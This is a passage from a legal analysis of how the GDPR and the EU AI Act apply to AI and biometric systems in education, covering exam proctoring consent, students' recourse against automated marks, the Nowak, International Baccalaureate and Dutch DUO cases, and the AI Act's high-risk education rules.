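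The university eCampus offered a course for future teachers, with 400 to 500 participants in each online class. Accreditation guidelines required it to verify their attendance. At first, participants confirmed their presence by clicking a pop-up window, but eCampus did not consider this reliable enough. From April 2024 it made them register with a photo of their face and one of their identity document. During a lesson the lecturer could start a check at any moment, and the software compared a new webcam picture with the registered one. The university warned in its privacy notice that anyone who did not consent could not attend.

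eCampus argued that consent was nevertheless free, because other institutions taught the course in person. In the decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), the authority followed the EDPB's guidelines, under which a controller cannot point to another provider's service. Otherwise the freedom of consent would depend on what competitors happened to offer and on whether the person found their service equivalent. This seems right for education in particular. A participant who is halfway through a course cannot easily move to another university, which may be far away or more expensive.

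eCampus had also claimed that no other method could certify attendance, but by November 2024, while the investigation was still open, it had gone back to the pop-up. The accreditation guidelines did not help its case either, because they did not mention biometrics and lacked the legal rank to authorise their use. The impact assessment it eventually submitted was a spreadsheet without a reliable date or a signature. The Garante fined eCampus €50,000, taking into account that it had cooperated and had made a legal error rather than broken the law on purpose.

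An alternative offered by the university can also be inadequate. The Open University of Catalonia used facial recognition in online exams from January 2022. Its rules allowed a manual identity check for students who justified needing one, according to a file of the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT. But consent means that a student can refuse without giving a reason. At UNIR, another online university in Spain, complainants to the Spanish authority, the AEPD, argued that consent was invalid because some students could not take the exam in person at all. Others objected to installing software that could access the computers where they kept banking apps, passwords and private messages.

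A university could in principle offer a genuine alternative to an automated exam by letting each student choose between a program and a human examiner, with the same criteria, fee and publication date. An administrator would record the choice, and the examiners would not see it. If human marking took six weeks longer and students needed their results to apply for jobs, the choice would no longer be equal. Offering the choice would also be expensive, because the university would have to keep enough examiners for everyone who might refuse the program, and universities usually buy such programs to save examiners' time.

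### When neither basis is enough

A university whose students cannot validly consent to biometric monitoring must still satisfy Article 9(2)(g) if it relies on its public task instead. That provision allows the use of sensitive data only for a substantial public interest, on the basis of a law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. Skellefteå, Bocconi and eCampus all lacked such a law.

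Spain has imposed the largest of these fines. In November 2025 the AEPD announced a €650,000 fine against the Valencian International University for using facial recognition in online exams (MLex, *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations*, 2025). The case began with a complaint about compulsory remote monitoring. According to summaries of Spanish press coverage in *AEPD Bans AI-Based Facial Recognition for Online University Exams in Spain* (2025), the authority found neither valid consent nor any other legal basis. Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* describes the outcome as a ban for all universities. The decision formally applies only to this university, but others without an enabling law are in the same position.

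Exam monitoring without biometrics has a better chance of being lawful. In June 2020 the Amsterdam District Court refused to stop the University of Amsterdam from supervising online exams with the program Proctorio, and accepted the public task as the legal basis. Mulassano's *Testing and distance learning* reports that the Garante also allows online supervision as such, but objects to the use of biometric data. A person who watches a webcam picture and compares it with an identity card does much the same job as an invigilator in an exam hall.

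Legislatures could pass the missing laws. Students would then lose even the formal right to refuse, but a parliament would have to debate the safeguards in public, which isn't required when institutions rely on consent. The Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus would partly fill the gap by allowing the use of biometric data to confirm someone's identity if the data, or the means of verification, remain under that person's sole control, for instance on their own phone. The system at eCampus would not qualify because it sent students' pictures to a server.

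Some uses are unlawful even if students consent. The AI Act effectively bans emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons, as *Legal perspectives on AI and the right to digital literacy in education* (2025) explains.

### Consent to unknown inferences

Consent must be informed as well as free, so it depends on transparency. Suppose a university asks students to let it analyse their log-ins "to support your studies". It trains a neural network on the data, and the network picks up a pattern of late nights and missed weeks that is typical of students with depression. Nobody planned this, and students cannot give informed consent to an inference that the university could not have told them about.

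One reply is that people can agree to something without understanding how it works. Patients consent to anaesthesia although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Recital 42 mentions only the controller's identity and the purposes, and the EDPB's longer list of what people need to know does not include the inner workings of a model. On this view, a student needs to know only that a program will estimate her risk of dropping out, that her tutor will see the estimate and may invite her to a meeting, and that the estimate can be wrong.

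This is a good reply where a program produces one score for one purpose. It is weaker if the university hasn't tested the program. A doctor can tell a patient about the risks of an anaesthetic because researchers have measured them. Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues, in *From data subjects to data suspects*, point to major accuracy problems in exam monitoring, including in recognising black students. A black student deciding whether to accept face recognition needs to know how often it fails for people like her. The failure rate is information about consequences, so the university must be able to provide it even on the narrower view.

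The reply also fails for sensitive inferences. Article 9(2)(a) requires explicit consent to the processing of "those personal data", meaning the sensitive data themselves. A student who agreed to have her log-ins analysed did not agree to the processing of data about her mental health, however clearly the university described its purpose. When an automated decision is based on consent, Article 13(2)(f) also requires meaningful information about the logic involved as well as the consequences, so a university that cannot describe the logic should not ask for consent to the decision.

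### Who agrees when asked

Asking for consent also affects which students end up in the data. A university might email all its students to ask whether they will take part in learning analytics, the analysis of data about how students learn. Some might agree, a few might refuse, and the rest might never reply.

Many students who don't reply to a university's email asking for consent may have left it unread rather than decided to refuse. But the GDPR doesn't count silence as consent, so the university could use only the data of those who agreed. If it relied on its public task instead, it could include all its students except those whose objections succeeded.

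The difference matters most if the missing students are also the ones who need help. Suppose 600 of 1,000 students consent to a dropout model and 60 of them later leave, while 80 of the 400 who don't consent leave. A model trained on the first group would estimate a dropout rate of 10%, although the true rate is 14%. Tutors would get no scores for the second group, and so no warning about 80 of the 140 students who leave.

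A university can avoid this gap by relying on its public task instead of consent, but it then includes students without asking them, even those who distrust it. To get out, these students have to use the right to object, which means explaining their personal situation to the university.

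## Recourse against an automated result

A student who withdraws her consent or objects to the use of her data can stop a program from marking her next essay, but this doesn't change the mark she already has. The GDPR offers her several forms of recourse against that mark, meaning ways to get someone to review it, correct it or compensate her for it.

| Form of recourse | Addressed to | Possible result | Main limit |
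|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, stating one's view, contesting the decision (Article 22(3)) | The university | A person reconsiders the result | Covers only automated decisions based on a contract or explicit consent |
| Access (Article 15) | The university | A copy of her data and, for an automated decision, an explanation | Leaves the result as it is |
| Rectification (Article 16) | The university | Correction of inaccurate data, completion of incomplete data | Does not turn wrong answers into right ones |
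| Complaint (Article 77) | The supervisory authority | An investigation and possibly an order | The authority decides how far to investigate |
| Court action (Article 79) | A court | A binding judgment against the university | Cost and time |
| Compensation (Article 82) | The university, then a court | Money | She has to prove damage |

The rights in Article 22(3) overlap, but each adds something different. Human intervention gives the student a person to deal with. By stating her view, she can give that person information the program did not have, for instance that the upload cut off her last page. Contesting the decision means demanding a different result, so the university has to address her reasons. The GDPR does not define these rights further and sets no rules on who conducts the review or whether the mark can go down.

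### When a law authorises the decision

A student at a state university usually cannot cite Article 22(3) against an automated mark, because that provision leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law to the authorising law. She has to find that law and see what safeguards it offers her.

Cyndecka's *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* treats human intervention as a minimum safeguard for every permitted automated decision. Recital 71 supports that as an aim, but the wording of Article 22 does not. Dutch law, for example, allows some automated decisions that do not involve profiling if they are necessary for a task in the public interest. A private body can comply by guaranteeing the three rights in Article 22(3), but public authorities need only take "suitable measures", which the law does not list.

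If the law authorising an automated decision contains no safeguards, it does not meet Article 22(2)(b), and the student can argue that the university had no right to automate the decision. This claim is stronger than a request for review, but slower, because a court would have to rule on the statute.

### The request

Suppose Ines, a student at a private college, could freely choose whether a program or an examiner marked her final essay. She gave explicit consent to the program, so Article 22(3) applies. On 1 June she learns that it gave her 41%, below the 50% she needs to pass.

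She has to know that no examiner read the essay and that the college, not its software supplier, must answer her. If the college's privacy notice wrongly describes the marking as the work of its tutors, she may never think of Article 22. She also has to know the college's own deadline for exam appeals, say 14 days. A request under the GDPR does not stop that clock, so she should lodge the appeal and the request on the same day, even though she doesn't yet know her reasons. Her request could read:

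> A program marked my essay of 12 May at 41%. I contest this mark under Article 22(3) of the GDPR and ask for a review by an examiner who has not seen it. Under Article 15, please send me the essay as the program received it, all scores and comments on it, and an explanation of how the program reached 41%.

The college doesn't have to find an examiner who hasn't seen the mark, but asking costs her nothing.

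Under Article 12(3), the college must tell her by 1 July what action it has taken. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many to deal with, but it must tell her so, and why, within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why within the month and tell her that she can complain or sue. If it doesn't reply, she can complain from 2 July. But if registration for the next year closes on 15 July, a reply on 1 September can be lawful but too late for her.

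### Nowak and the right to rectification

Ines can demand her exam script because the CJEU held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data. According to the judgment, Nowak, a trainee accountant, failed an open-book exam for the fourth time in autumn 2009, and the accountancy institute rejected his challenge to the result in March 2010. In May he asked for all the data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but kept the script. In July the Irish commissioner declined to investigate, using a provision on frivolous or vexatious complaints. Three courts ruled against Nowak before the Supreme Court allowed his appeal and referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in his favour in December 2017, more than seven years after his request.

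The right of access applies whether or not national exam rules let candidates see their scripts, but it doesn't cover the exam questions. If the program's comment on an answer is "part (b) missing", Ines may have to get the question paper some other way to understand it. She should ask early, because the Court saw no need, in principle, to keep identifiable scripts once nobody can challenge the result.

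The Irish government and the commissioner had worried that candidates would use data protection law to correct their answers. The Court replied that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The institute collected the answers to find out what the candidate knew at the time, and his mistakes show precisely that. A wrong answer is therefore accurate data about what he knew. But the Court gave three examples of real inaccuracy:

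- the exam body mixes up scripts and attributes someone else's answers to the candidate
- part of the script gets lost
- the examiner's comments do not accurately record the examiner's own evaluation

The first two examples easily apply to a program. If the software read only four of Ines's six pages, the college has to correct the error, which she can see in the copy it sends her.

The third example is harder to apply to a program because it assumes an examiner whose opinion exists separately from the record of it. A program's output is its evaluation, so the evaluation and the record can differ only through a technical fault, for example if the program calculates 61% and the student database stores 41%. On this reading, a mark that faithfully records a bad evaluation is accurate, and the student cannot use Article 16 to have it corrected.

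One can also argue from the Court's test of purpose. The college produces the mark to measure how well Ines understands her subject. If the program took off points for phrasing typical of second-language writers, although the marking criteria exclude style, the mark measures something else and is inaccurate for its purpose. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines partly support this reading because they apply rectification to both the score and the data used to produce it. Cyndecka goes further and reads *Nowak* as applying the principle of accuracy to the assessment of academic work in general.

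That is more than the Court decided. If every doubtful mark were inaccurate data, supervisory authorities would become a second exam board, and nothing in *Nowak* supports that. The argument from purpose is convincing where a student can show that the program used a wrong fact or a factor that the criteria exclude, but weak where she only thinks her answer deserved more points. For that dispute she needs Article 22(3) or the college's own appeal procedure.

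When a college uses an AI detector, a student's right to rectification depends on what the college records. "The detector returned 87%" is accurate if the detector did return that score, but "The student used a language model" is a claim about what happened, and the student can ask the college to correct it if it is false. While the college checks, Article 18 lets her demand that it restrict its use of the disputed data.

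### The review

Ines's review can fail even if the college appoints an examiner with full authority to change the mark. An examiner who sees the 41% before reading the essay may look for faults that justify it. Researchers use the term automation bias for this tendency to defer to a machine. The marking studies described earlier mostly compared programs with examiners who worked separately, so they don't show how often an examiner would correct a wrong mark she had already seen.

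The college could test whether reviewers catch the program's errors by planting some. It could lower the program's marks on 50 of 200 scripts by 15 points, give all 200 to reviewers, and count how many of the 50 they restored and how many correct marks they changed. Counting how many marks change on review would not show this, because examiners also differ when there is no error to correct. In the exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, two human graders differed by about 7% of the total on average. If a fresh examiner gives Ines 48%, the change may be ordinary variation between graders, and she still fails. A student with 46% might pass after a review that corrected no error.

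Reviewing a flag for AI-written text is harder still. Suppose that language models wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 40 of these and 2% of the 950 that students wrote. Students then wrote 19 of the 59 flagged essays, almost a third. Rereading the flagged essays gives a lecturer little evidence of who wrote them, because a good student and a good model can write the same paragraph. She needs evidence that the detector didn't have, such as drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation with the student about the essay.

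Regulators' advice is less specific. In May 2025, a lawyer for Malta's data protection authority told higher-education providers to avoid solely automated decisions and keep humans in charge (IDPC, 2025). *Designing GDPR-Compliant Explainable AI for Student Assessment* (2026) finds that universities lack concrete guidance on turning the right to review into working procedures. It proposes a file for each decision and reviews timed to fit the academic calendar. That would deal with Ines's problem in July, but the paper illustrates its design with a conceptual case, so it cannot show whether reviewers would catch more errors.

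Once an examiner has properly considered the essay and confirmed the 41%, a person has made the decision, and Article 22 gives Ines little further recourse. If she still disagrees, she is in the same position as any student with a low mark from a lecturer, and courts are usually reluctant to replace an examiner's academic judgement with their own.

### The complaint

Suppose instead that the college replies in one line that it has "checked and confirmed" the mark. Ines can complain free of charge to the supervisory authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. She has to describe a breach of data protection law, such as the college's failure to review her mark or explain it; a low mark alone is not enough. The authority can order the college to carry out the review or explain the result, but it will not mark the essay.

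Authorities must investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate" (Article 57(1)(f)). Norway's authority, Datatilsynet (2024), explained how it applies this standard when it closed a case about school data because of its internal priorities. It weighs how serious the matter is, how likely an infringement is to lead to corrective measures, its own priorities, and anything else that makes an investigation less appropriate. It was considering a broader survey of municipalities instead, which may well help more pupils but doesn't give the complainant a decision on the facts.

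Complaints that cross borders can take much longer, because authorities in several countries have to cooperate. An October 2019 complaint about recruitment ended in January 2025, when the Dutch authority, which led the case, found no infringement and the other authorities involved agreed (EDPB, 2025). A student who complained about an admissions program would probably complete a degree elsewhere in that time.

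Under Article 78, Ines can take the authority to court if it doesn't tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months. She can also challenge its decision there. In a second SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that national courts must review such decisions fully, on the facts as well as the law.

### The International Baccalaureate grades of 2020

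An authority that does take up a case can seek to change far more than one student's mark. In August 2020, Datatilsynet proposed to make an international exam organisation redo its grades.

The International Baccalaureate (IB) is a school-leaving qualification that a Swiss-based organisation offers in about 150 countries. In March 2020 the organisation cancelled the written exams because of the pandemic. It calculated final grades from coursework, teachers' predicted grades and a factor called "school context". More than 170,000 students received results in July, and thousands got much lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) wrote to the organisation about the complaints it had received, but could do little more than ask for information, because schools in Norway teach the IB outside the national system.

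Datatilsynet had stronger powers, since grades are personal data. On 8 August it issued a draft decision, which O'Hare and Amparbeng summarise in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. The authority considered the grades unfair because they depended partly on how other students at the school had done, and not transparent because the organisation had not disclosed the weights of the three factors. It also considered them inaccurate because school context might not reflect a student's own ability. This last objection is the most convincing form of the argument from purpose, because the disputed factor was not about the student. Tobias Judin, who headed the authority's international section, argued that the model confined students to a segment based on their school's past results, according to the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection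 and GDPR* (2021).

The International Baccalaureate disputed this description in its *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* (2020), denying that school context was based on earlier students' performance. It described the factor as a relationship between the accuracy of predicted grades, performance in coursework and exams, and final outcomes. If that is right, attending a weak school did not in itself lower a student's grade, but attending one whose teachers had predicted too optimistically in earlier years might have. The objection about accuracy still applies, because the student had no part in those predictions either.

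On 17 August, before the deadline for its reply to Datatilsynet, the organisation raised many grades worldwide. About 700 of 3,020 schools had asked for a review of their students' results. Under the new rule, students received their grade for internally assessed coursework, which IB examiners had marked, unless their teachers had predicted a grade two or more below it, and no grade went down. A student with a predicted grade of 6, a coursework grade of 5 and an original final grade of 4 now got a 5. A teacher's prediction could not raise a student's result above the coursework grade, so students kept complaining that the organisation ignored the predictions.

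The organisation's lawyers denied any infringement. According to *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they also denied that Norway had jurisdiction. They argued that Britain's authority should lead because the relevant operations were in Cardiff. In December, Mishcon de Reya (2020) announced that it was acting for students and parents in a data protection challenge. Datatilsynet was still presenting the case at a university lecture in March 2021, but it does not appear to have issued a final order, and the students' challenge does not appear to have led to a judgment.

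The students who benefited therefore owed their new grades to the organisation's own decision, which it attributed to evidence from schools. The Norwegian draft may have added to the pressure, but so may the British government's decision to abandon England's calculated grades on the same day. It remains undecided whether a supervisory authority can order new grades because the old ones are inaccurate.

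### Court action and compensation

Ines can also sue the college under Article 79, whether or not she complains to the data protection authority. She can sue in the country where the college is established or in the country where she lives. If she sues a foreign public authority over how it exercised its public powers, which may include a state university's exams, she can sue only in that authority's country.

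Article 82 entitles her to compensation for financial and other damage. In May 2023, the Court of Justice set out the conditions in a case about the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to predict people's political leanings. One man felt insulted by the party affinity the algorithm attributed to him and demanded €1,000. The Court held that people are entitled to compensation only if a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness.

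Ines would find it hard to prove causation. Suppose the college broke the law by refusing her a review, and she lost a job offer because she had failed. If a proper review would still have failed her, at 44%, she would have lost the job anyway. To prove otherwise, she would need a credible new mark. Distress at getting no answer is easier to link to the breach, but courts tend to award little for it.

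### The Dutch student grants

Individual lawsuits did not produce the largest payments to students over a biased score. In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents get a higher basic grant, currently by about €2,300 a year. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. Staff used the scores to choose which students inspectors should visit, and after some of the visits DUO reclaimed the grant and imposed a fine.

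Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* names them as the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico, the youth programme NOS op 3 and the newspaper *Trouw*. They had asked lawyers who represented accused students. DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) mentions 32 lawyers and 376 cases. About 97% of the students in the court cases had a migration background. That figure was far too high to ignore, although it covers only students who found a lawyer and so doesn't measure the bias among everyone DUO visited.

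A member of parliament said in a debate of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that around 400 students had gone to court since 2012. DUO lost a quarter of the cases. But the pattern in which students DUO chose could be seen only by comparing cases, and it stayed hidden for eleven years, probably because each court had to decide whether one student lived at one address.

The education minister immediately stopped the use of the risk model and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate, as he told the Tweede Kamer. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, published its findings that November. DUO had given higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. It had based these criteria on "experience and common sense", DataGuidance reports. DUO did not record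 migration background, but students with a non-European background scored higher on the criteria. The AP found no objective justification for the criteria and concluded that the method was discriminatory and the processing therefore unlawful, according to Computable. DUO had also never evaluated how well the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

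Random checks in 2014 and 2017 would have given DUO a reason to reconsider, because they provided too little statistical support for using age and type of education as criteria. The third criterion, distance from the parents' home, was consistently linked to misuse of the grant, but that does not settle whether DUO could justify its effect on students from particular backgrounds.

The human part of the procedure made the bias worse. Staff had the authority to depart from the risk scores, and they picked students who lived within two kilometres of their parents more often than the scores warranted. Even among students with low scores, those of non-European descent received more visits than others, according to national statistics office figures reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. Although this evidence concerns fraud checks rather than marking, it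 is a serious warning to any university that relies on human judgement alone to correct a biased program. Because employees chose whom to visit, the selection would probably have fallen outside Article 22, leaving students without the rights in Article 22(3).

Few students sought individual recourse, even after the scandal broke. A court ruled in one student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence illegally, so others could expect to win if they asked for a reassessment. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports that only 23 had asked for one when the minister decided to repay everyone. He set aside €61 million for about 10,000 current and former students. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports that the first €200,000 went to several dozen of them in early 2025.

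In April 2026 a new minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable for the students' damage and added a compensation scheme. Cursor gives the details:

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Students whom DUO fined or whose grant it reclaimed | 10,000 | €2,000, on top of the repayment |
| Students who had a visit without financial consequences | 12,000 | €500 |
| Students whose grant DUO cut after pilot checks between 2009 and 2012 | 1,000 | Possible compensation if they come forward |

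Students can refuse the fixed sum and ask for an individual assessment of their damage, which may take until 2030. The scheme has a budget of €80 million, half of which will go on running it. If everyone in the first two groups took the fixed sum, the payments would come to about €26 million. The state will also pay students who had cheated, because the evidence against them was unlawful too. Some taxpayers will object, but separating these students from the honest ones would have meant relying on the same home visits again. A student who takes the fixed sum doesn't have to prove that the visit caused her damage, as a claimant under Article 82 would.

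### The proposed limit on access requests

Most of these routes start with a student asking for her data, and the Digital Omnibus would make it easier to refuse such requests. Under Article 12(5), a controller can charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it must prove this. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this rule to requests by people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. It also proposed treating very broad requests as excessive and lowering the burden of proof on controllers.

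The case for a change is that some people exercise the right in order to extract money. They may provoke a refusal to claim damages, or offer to withdraw a request in return for payment. A small school with a part-time data protection officer can spend days on one such request. A change could build on some existing case law. In January 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who had sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. It held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show an abusive intention.

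The Commission's wording would reach much further than such cases. Nowak asked for his script after his challenge to the exam result had failed, and an exam board could easily have described that as a purpose other than data protection. In October 2023, the Court let a patient have a free copy of his dental records although he wanted them for a claim against his dentist, because people do not have to give reasons for a request. The Commission's text would put that ruling in doubt. A student contesting an automated decision would have a good answer to that objection, since the Court regards contesting such decisions as a main purpose of the right to an explanation, but a student contesting an ordinary mark from a lecturer would not. The rule on broad requests is also unfair to people who cannot know what data a controller holds. The Austrian pupil with the Microsoft account could hardly have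 asked specifically about data sent to companies she had never dealt with.

The Council of the EU's draft of May 2026 addresses much of this criticism. It drops the test of whether a request serves purposes other than data protection, the lower burden of proof and the rule on broad requests. A controller would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, and repeated requests would not automatically be excessive. Its examples of abuse include demanding a benefit in return for withdrawing a request and deliberately provoking a breach to claim compensation.

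Two of the Council's additions could still cause problems in education. One treats a request as abusive if the person means to harm court proceedings or deliberately burden a public authority. If a student union helped 400 students send the same letter about an automated exam, the university might accuse them of deliberately burdening it. The university would have to prove this against each student, and wanting an explanation of one's own mark is a good defence, but a refusal could still delay a student past the deadline for an appeal. The other addition would apply the same idea of excessiveness to complaints to supervisory authorities, so a student wrongly accused of abuse by the university could face the same objection when she complained.

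## What remains uncovered in education, and what the AI Act adds

A school's software can harm pupils in at least five ways even if the school meets every requirement of the GDPR. These harms can occur when privacy notices are complete and readable, each use of data has a legal basis, the school explains automated decisions, and a competent teacher reviews any decision that a pupil contests. The EU's AI Act deals with some of these harms, although most of its rules for schools will not apply until December 2027.

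### No proof that a tool measures learning

A privacy notice describes what a marking program does with pupils' essays, and an explanation gives the reasons for one pupil's mark. Neither has to show that the mark reflects what the pupil learned, which test designers call validity. Suppose good pupils at a school tend to write long essays. A program that mostly counts words will give marks fairly close to the teachers' marks, at least until pupils find out how it works. The school could disclose the word count and explain every mark correctly while using a test that measures learning poorly.

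The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and their use to be fair, and the school must prove that it meets both requirements. Norway's data protection authority relied on these principles in 2020 when it objected to the International Baccalaureate's calculated grades. The principles are most useful where a mark depends on something other than the pupil's own work, such as her school's record. The word counter uses only her essay, and it counts correctly. To call its marks inaccurate, a supervisory authority would have to decide what good writing is, and it has neither the expertise nor the mandate for that. Bellas and colleagues advise schools to choose AI systems that have been shown to improve education elsewhere, but the GDPR does not require anyone to look for such evidence.

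### Tools that only advise the teacher

Suppose a program proposes 41% for an essay, and the lecturer reads the essay and enters 43%. Without the proposal she might have given 52%, though she probably couldn't say whether she would have. Because she made the decision, the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions do not oblige the university to explain the program's logic. The student can find out about the 41% by requesting a copy of her data, but the university can leave the figure unexplained.

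A program that influences a lecturer's marking can push the marks of the same kind of student in the same direction in every department that uses it, whereas the quality of the previous essay in the pile affects students more or less at random. The GDPR still has a reasonable defence, because students get a mark from a person who can give reasons for it, as they always have. Lecturers are also open to many other influences that they don't disclose, such as a colleague's remark or that previous essay. If the lecturer merely follows the program, the SCHUFA ruling may bring the mark back under Article 22.

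### Many small decisions

An adaptive maths program sets a pupil one exercise on each of 180 school days. A standard exercise takes her one step through the curriculum and an easy one half a step. If the program underestimates her ability and sets the easy exercise on 60 of those days, she finishes the year at step 150 instead of 180, a sixth of a year behind. No single choice sets her back more than half a step, so she and her parents never face a decision whose effect is significant enough to contest.

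A lawyer could argue that the whole path is one decision, since the Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly. The argument is convincing if the school uses the program's estimate at the end of the year to put the pupil in a lower set, because that is a single event with a date. It is harder to apply if nobody ever moves her. Small errors may correct themselves, since the program revises its estimate after every answer and the teacher can step in, but this depends on which exercises the program sets. If it sets mostly easy ones, it collects little evidence that the pupil could solve harder ones.

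### Bias that shows only across a cohort

A pupil cannot tell from a correct explanation of her own mark whether the program is biased against pupils like her, and often her school cannot either. Suppose a program fails 10% of native speakers and 15% of second-language writers whose essays are just as good. In a school with 40 second-language writers, it would fail about six of them instead of four, but an unbiased program would also fail six or more about one time in five. Among 4,000 such pupils nationwide, the program would fail about 600 instead of 400. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference, but a pupil cannot check for it because she has a right only to her own data.

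The GDPR's protections go beyond individual complaints. A supervisory authority can investigate without a complaint, non-profit bodies can represent many people, and the controller must be able to prove that it treats people fairly. The Dutch authority found that DUO's fraud checks on students were discriminatory, but only more than a decade after the checks began. Proving bias also requires data on language or origin, so a school that collects as little data as possible, as the GDPR requires, may be unable to test its own software.

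### Explanations that don't help anyone learn

Bellas and colleagues take a list of education's particular needs from a 2022 paper by Khosravi and colleagues. A complaint also requires some of these, such as accountability and compliance with data protection law. Others are about learning. Explanations should help students reflect on their work and plan it, follow what is known about teaching, and avoid creating misconceptions. Bellas and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can serve everyone. One of their examples is Emma, a fictional ten-year-old who has trouble with fractions and uses an AI tutoring system for maths.

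| Audience | What the explanation should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | Tell her, in words for her age, why she got an exercise | Her earlier mistakes with fractions led to this exercise. |
| Her parents | Give the main point quickly | The program noticed her difficulty with fractions and adapted her exercises. |
| Her teacher | Show the teaching method behind the system and help the teacher decide whether to overrule it | A report traces how her algebra improved and which factors contributed. |
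| People responsible for the curriculum | Reveal patterns across pupils | Girls get 30% fewer advanced exercises than boys who perform equally well. |

One sample explanation is the rule that the system recommends more exercises on the underlying concept if a student scores below 70% on fractions. This would be ideal for a complaint, because it is short and Emma's parents can check it against her score. But it doesn't tell Emma what she is doing wrong. Suppose she adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 2/5. An explanation about fractions rather than the program would help her more, such as that 2/5 is less than 1/2 and so cannot be the sum.

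Data protection law was never meant to teach students, and feedback is the teacher's job, so this gap is a limit of the GDPR rather than a defect. The gap still matters to a school with little time and money. Bellas and colleagues warn that teachers could lose a lot of time explaining systems to learners, and that people may come to treat the explanations as more important than the problems the systems are supposed to solve.

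Teachers also need performance figures that they can interpret. Recall, for example, is the share of AI-written texts that a detector catches, so it does not measure false accusations. Yet Bellas and colleagues take a recall of 99% to mean that one student in 100 may be wrongly accused. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, the detector could have caught every AI-written one, a recall of 100%, and still have wrongly flagged the same 19 students.

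### The AI Act's rules for education

The AI Act of 2024 resembles product-safety law more than data protection law. It puts most duties on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A school is normally both the deployer and the controller under the GDPR.

The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed admissions formula is therefore probably outside the Act. DUO's risk score may have been outside it too, because people had chosen its criteria. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI systems.

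The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists these by intended use, and point 3 names four uses in education. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for most of these uses.

| High-risk use | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions | A program that evaluates applications; automatic assignment of children to schools; a scholarship eligibility check | A chatbot that answers questions about admission; a website that suggests suitable courses |
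| (b) Evaluating learning outcomes | Marking that counts towards a final grade | A language app that students use by choice and that leads to no certificate |
| (c) Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | A placement test; an assessment of who moves to a higher-level course | |
| (d) Monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that watches candidates through a webcam | |

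A school cannot take a system off this list by leaving the final decision to a teacher, because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. The provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting applications by course level or averaging existing grades. It cannot claim one for a system that profiles people, and the European Commission expects that systems for these four uses will often profile people.

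It is unclear whether AI detectors count as high-risk under the AI Act. Bellas and colleagues describe Emil, a fictional 16-year-old who fails a history project because a detector flagged it. They class the detector as high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes. A supplier could dispute this classification because a detector estimates who wrote a text rather than what the writer has learned, and because a project written at home is not obviously a "test" under (d).

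Article 5(1)(f) goes further than the high-risk rules and bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice. It does not stop exam software from detecting that a candidate has looked away from the screen, but the software may not infer that she is anxious. An emotion-recognition system that qualifies for an exception can still be high-risk.

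Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A school would then no longer need bargaining power to get this information. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias and overriding its output. The school has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

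Students receive less information than the school does. Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell them that a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services such as education, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the possible harm, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, allows a school to reuse the relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment.

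Public authorities must also register their use of such a system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. The public can read these entries, whereas the GDPR requires no such publication.

### Two rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. A student who wants an explanation of a fully automated mark would therefore still rely mainly on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

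| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
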